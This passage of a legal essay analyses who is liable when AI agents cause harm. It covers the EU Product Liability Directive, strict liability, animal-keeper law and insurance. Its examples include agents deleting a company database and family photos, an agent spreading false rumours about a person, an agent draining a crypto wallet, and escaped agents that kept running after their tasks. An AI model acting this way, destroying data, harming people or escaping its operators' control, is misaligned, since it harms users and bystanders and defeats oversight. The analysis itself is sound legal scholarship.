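A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people can be expected to use the product and connect it to other products, and how any ability to keep learning affects it. Under the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Warnings don't make an unsafe product safe, so a notice that "AI can make mistakes" would not protect the vendor.

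The directive sets no acceptable error rate, so it is still unclear how many mistakes the public must tolerate. Suppose a freight agent leaves out one battery warning in 10,000 shipments, and human clerks leave out two. The vendor will argue that its agent is safer than the clerks, and the claimant will argue that software should never lose a warning it has received. The parties no longer have to dispute whether the vendor's staff were careful, but they may spend just as long disputing how safe the agent had to be.

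Manufacturers also have a defence if the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. This defence looks weak for agents that delete data or lose instructions, because published incidents have made both failures well known. A manufacturer that can still update its agent also cannot rely only on what experts knew at launch.

### Which losses count

The directive compensates people, but not companies, for death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for damaged property and lost or corrupted data. It excludes property used only for work and data used even partly for work. For example, it covers damage to a laptop that holds both invoices and holiday photos, but not the loss of a spreadsheet that mixes household and business accounts.

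Most disputes over AI agents so far would fall outside these rules, even if they had happened in the EU after the starting date.

| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The stand that burned at the trade fair | No | The exhibitor used it only for business |
| A visitor's burns from the same fire | Yes, if a defect caused the fire | Personal injury |
| Hugging Face's costs after the break-in | No | The claimant is a company |
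| PocketOS's deleted database | No | The claimant is a company, and the data was for business |
| The driver's more expensive rental car | No | Purely financial loss |
| The rejection of Workday applicants | No | Discrimination |

ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves its customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. Under the directive, a company that sells an agent under its own brand would have to pay if the agent injured someone, but not if the agent only lost the customer's money. This limit is serious because agents mostly handle accounts, contracts and business records.

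### Where control returns

Control affects who pays under the directive, even though liability doesn't depend on who directed a particular act. The directive treats a component or modification as within the "manufacturer's control" if the manufacturer adds or makes it, or agrees to someone else doing so. A manufacturer also keeps control of a product for as long as it can supply updates.

Control determines which parts of a product a manufacturer is liable for, and for how long. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. It can't use this defence if the defect comes from software, a connected service or a missing safety update that is still within its control.

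Under the EU Product Liability Directive, a vendor that can update an agent after selling it counts as having control, so it gains no legal advantage by neglecting the agent. The International Court of Justice applied a narrower idea of control when it refused to count the United States' unused power over the Contras.

The rule on consent is easier to exploit. According to the recitals, a manufacturer doesn't consent to a connection just by making it technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to prohibit a service. Suppose one vendor tests outside agents and approves fifty of them for use with its assistant, while a second lets its assistant call any agent on the internet. The first vendor is probably liable for defects in all fifty, while the second can argue that it is liable for none. A court could still find the second vendor's assistant itself defective, since the vendor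 could foresee that it would connect to unsafe agents, but the claimant would have to prove that additional defect.

### How the presumptions help when traces are incomplete

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But once the claimant shows that the claim is plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The defendant may have to compile new documents and present them clearly. For example, a court could ask for a readable account of what an agent did instead of a transcript of several million tokens.

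The court then presumes that the product was defective if any of the following is true:

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal or foreseeable use.

If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court also presumes the causal link. In complex cases where proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court then presumes it. The recitals mention AI in this context, and a claimant can show this difficulty without explaining how the system works. Defendants can rebut all these presumptions.

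This would help a visitor burned at the trade fair. If the instrument maker's trace contains the booking but not the brief, nobody can tell whether the orchestrator or the freight subagent lost the battery warning. If the maker built both, the visitor doesn't need to know which one did, because the defective product is the whole system.

A company that never kept logs still has an advantage, since it can only disclose evidence it has. The recitals treat missing logs as grounds for presuming a defect only where the law required the product to be able to record them, and the AI Act's logging duties won't cover most freight agents. But a company without logs will also find it harder to rebut a presumption. The disclosure duty applies only to the defendant, so in a chain of several companies, national procedure determines whether a claimant can get records from anyone else.

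### National laws and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The EU Product Liability Directive requires member states to change their national law by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in late summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps and five had made no visible progress. On 1 December, Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) told German readers to expect the new rules on the 9th. Three days later, Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reported that Austria's government had not yet sent its bill to parliament. If a country is late, a victim generally can't use the directive directly against a private company, although judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

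National laws will also differ slightly. Reed Smith notes that Finland will continue to exclude the defence based on the state of knowledge, while Germany will keep it for most products. Finland and Sweden have also drafted easier conditions for the fallback in complex cases, which may conflict with the directive.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law for fault-based claims, the AI Liability Directive. It would have helped claimants get evidence about high-risk AI and link a defendant's fault to what the AI did. Companies could also have relied on it, so it might have helped some of the businesses that the product rules leave out. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

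After the Hugging Face break-in, some members of the European Parliament asked for the withdrawn AI liability proposal to be revived. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialists and Greens argued that AI companies should be liable for harm as other manufacturers are. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a new law to cover testing and development too. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. However, regulators can fine companies under the AI Act but can't award compensation to victims. Interviewed in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the non-profit Future of Life Institute said politicians were concerned that the public and European businesses aren't fully protected when large AI companies' experiments go wrong.

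### A consumer's assistant and an outside agent

Suppose a man in Budapest asks the AI assistant on his phone to remove duplicates from his family photos. The assistant finds another company's photo agent online and gives it access to his cloud storage. The photo agent deletes 4,000 originals. Both products went on sale after the new rules began to apply.

The photo agent is a related service if the assistant needs it to perform one of its functions. It is a component if it is integrated into or connected with the assistant, but the assistant's vendor is liable for it only if the connection was within the vendor's control. Here the vendor only made the connection possible, and the assistant could have used a different agent. The photo agent is therefore best treated as a separate product, and its developer is the manufacturer.

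A photo company whose agent sorts pictures can't avoid the directive by calling the agent a service. The directive doesn't cover services as such, but it does cover software that customers use over the internet. If the company's employees had sorted the pictures by hand, a claim would fall outside the directive.

The answer changes if the vendor advertised photo clean-up as part of its assistant and relied on this agent to do it. The agent would then be a related service and a component, and the man could sue both companies for the agent's defect. The recitals give a similar example of a smart television whose maker presents a video app as included. The maker is liable for the app's defects even if the buyer has to download the app from another company's website.

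When the photo agent is a separate product, the man has a good case against the photo company, because deleting originals instead of duplicates looks like an obvious malfunction. The assistant may also have been defective if it gave the agent permission to delete files permanently when moving them to a recycling folder would have been enough. If the assistant told the agent to delete the wrong files, it may have been the only defective product. The man can use the presumptions, but he has to establish a defect in each product whose maker he sues, so each company has a reason to keep a trace that could clear it.

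If the photo company is outside the EU and has no importer or representative there, he could ask the assistant's vendor to identify a supplier. It is arguable whether a vendor "distributes" an agent that its assistant picks. If it does, and has no record of which agent the assistant called, the vendor would probably become liable itself a month after his request.

He may not receive much compensation. If a free backup exists, he may have no financial loss. Otherwise he can claim the cost of recovering the files, but compensation for their sentimental value depends on national law. He could not claim under the directive for any photos he had also used for work.

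### Strict liability for principals

Some proposals would instead make the principal strictly liable for whatever the agent does. This would cover deployers as well as manufacturers, and it could cover business losses. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes the kind of case this rule might solve. A user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent starts several subagents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the agents, and the user can say that the request was lawful and that the software did the copying without being told to. Strict liability would remove that defence.

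Another argument for strict liability is based on insurance. In 1944, Justice Roger Traynor of California argued that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among its customers. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) applies this point to AI companies. Most victims can't insure against harm from an agent they never chose, or spread its cost.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) objects that liability deters nothing if the principal had no practical way to prevent the harm, and may be unfair. Strict liability can't make a company take precautions that don't exist, but it can still lead the company to use fewer agents or keep them away from dangerous jobs. On fairness, the victim needs compensation in any case, and the principal at least chose to use the agent and expected to benefit from it. Herbosch raises a different problem, that some of AI's benefits go to people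 other than those who build and use it. A company that must pay for all the harm but receives only part of the benefit may give up projects that are worthwhile overall.

*How to Count AIs* proposes a special kind of company for AI agents, with limited liability for the people behind it. Roman law had a similar compromise. According to Mukherjee and Chang, a master was fully liable for a deal he ordered an enslaved person to make, but for other deals connected with a fund that the enslaved person managed, he owed only up to the fund's value. A cap like this might suit an agent with a purchasing budget, since sellers could check the budget first. It would work badly for the trade-fair fire, because the $500 freight budget is unrelated to the fire's $900,000 cost.

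### Dogs and their owners

*Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (Harvard, 2026), by Jordi Weinstock, sorts AI systems by danger and ownership, using dogs and their wild relatives as a model, and gives an example of each combination. Weinstock developed the framework with Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain.

| | Clear owner | No clear owner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less dangerous | Pomeranian: Air Canada's chatbot | Fox: an agent that spread false rumours about a person who had rejected its code |
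| More dangerous | Pit bull: military AI | Wolf: an agent that empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet |

In Weinstock's framework, owners are liable for the agents he calls Pomeranians and pit bulls. For the other two types, he wants rules that discourage people from running agents without an owner. A bank's website could turn away any agent without a "collar" identifying its owner, and a shop could let agents browse but not buy. He also suggests giving agents a legal status like incorporation, so that victims could sue them. The framework's main advantage is that it deals with agents that have nobody behind them to sue, which strict liability for principals can't do.

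But if the law treated escaped agents as wolves, a company could benefit from losing control of them. Farrar presents the Hugging Face attack as one version of the wolf scenario, although investigators soon established that the agents were OpenAI's. England's Animals Act 1971 has a better rule, under which the last keeper of an animal remains its keeper until someone else takes it over. Applied to AI, that rule would leave OpenAI responsible for its escaped agents. It would also cover what Zittrain calls "set it and forget it" agents, which keep running after their task has ended.

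Under another part of the same Act, the keeper of an ordinary dog is strictly liable only if they knew about the trait that made it dangerous. This would be a less useful model for AI because it would again favour a company that avoided finding out what its agents were doing.

### Self-driving cars and compulsory insurance

Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) starts from British law on self-driving cars. When an approved car is driving itself, the person inside is largely protected from liability for how it drives, and responsibility moves to the companies behind the technology. Interface sorts AI agents into five levels of autonomy. Users would bear most of the liability at the lowest levels, where they closely supervise narrow tasks. At the highest level, where the agent decides when and how to act, more of the liability would fall on developers, including the model provider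 and the company that built the software around the model. This would give developers a reason to add approval steps, which would put their agents on a lower level.

Users could take advantage of this too. If switching off approvals had reduced PocketOS's share of the liability, it would have had a reason to take that risk. Interface recognises this problem and would keep some liability with users, who choose which agents to deploy. It also points out that British regulators must authorise self-driving cars, while nobody authorises AI agents, and that researchers don't yet have a reliable way to measure an agent's autonomy. And however autonomous an orchestrator is, its developer doesn't know what is in the crate, while the instrument maker's manager does.

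British car law also requires insurance, and the insurer pays the victim first, then tries to recover the money from the company responsible. This arrangement would have helped the other exhibitor more than any rule about control, because the exhibitor could have been paid without anyone tracing the chain, even though the broker was insolvent. Premiums would also put a price on the risk. If one shipment in 10,000 led to a $900,000 fire, the expected cost would be $90 a shipment, and a company whose agent reliably passed on battery warnings should pay less.

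*The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes to start with full liability for the person or company behind an agent and move gradually towards compulsory insurance and cryptocurrency deposits. Its concern is that full liability would lead these sponsors to control their agents tightly. Tight control seems more like an advantage when agents can start fires or empty accounts.

Insurance would be harder to arrange for agents than for cars. Car accidents mostly happen one at a time, but thousands of companies may use the same model, and a faulty update could produce claims from all of them in the same week. Insurers also have little claims history to base prices on. If they charge too much or refuse cover, a legal requirement to insure would in effect ban agents for all but large companies. A sensible first step would be to require insurance only for agents that handle dangerous goods or large payments.

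### Singapore's guidance

Singapore released its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI at Davos on 22 January 2026. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) found no other formal framework specifically for agentic AI at the time. Singapore's framework describes agentic AI as systems that use AI agents to plan over several steps to reach a goal, and notes that there is no agreement on exactly what an agent is.

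The framework is guidance, so nobody has to follow it, and a company that ignores it isn't liable to a victim for that reason alone. In a negligence case, a court might still use it as evidence of what a careful deployer would have done. A government can also revise guidance much faster than a statute, which is useful when the technology changes every few months.

### Small developers and open-weight models

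Strict liability is hardest on small companies, because one large claim can bankrupt them and they have less bargaining power over insurance and contracts. The EU directive gives some help to software makers with fewer than 50 staff and limited turnover. A company that builds their component into a product can agree not to recover compensation from them, but the injured person can still sue them directly.

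The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Without this exemption, a university that published an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, could face claims over products it had never heard of. A company that gives away a model to attract paying customers may not qualify, nor may one whose licence restricts how people use the model.

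The exemption shifts liability to whoever builds the free model into a commercial product. A two-person company that does this is liable for the model's hidden flaws as well as its own mistakes, and has nobody to recover the damages it pays from. That gives it a reason to test the model first, but it may not have the money or skill to find a flaw that the model's developers missed.

The victim could also find that nobody is liable under the directive. If the small company counts only as someone who substantially modified the model, it can avoid liability by proving that the defect was in a part it didn't change, and the original developer may be exempt. Courts could avoid this result by treating a finished agent as a new product with the model as a component. That would be the better reading, since the company chose the model, gave the agent its tools and sold it to the public.
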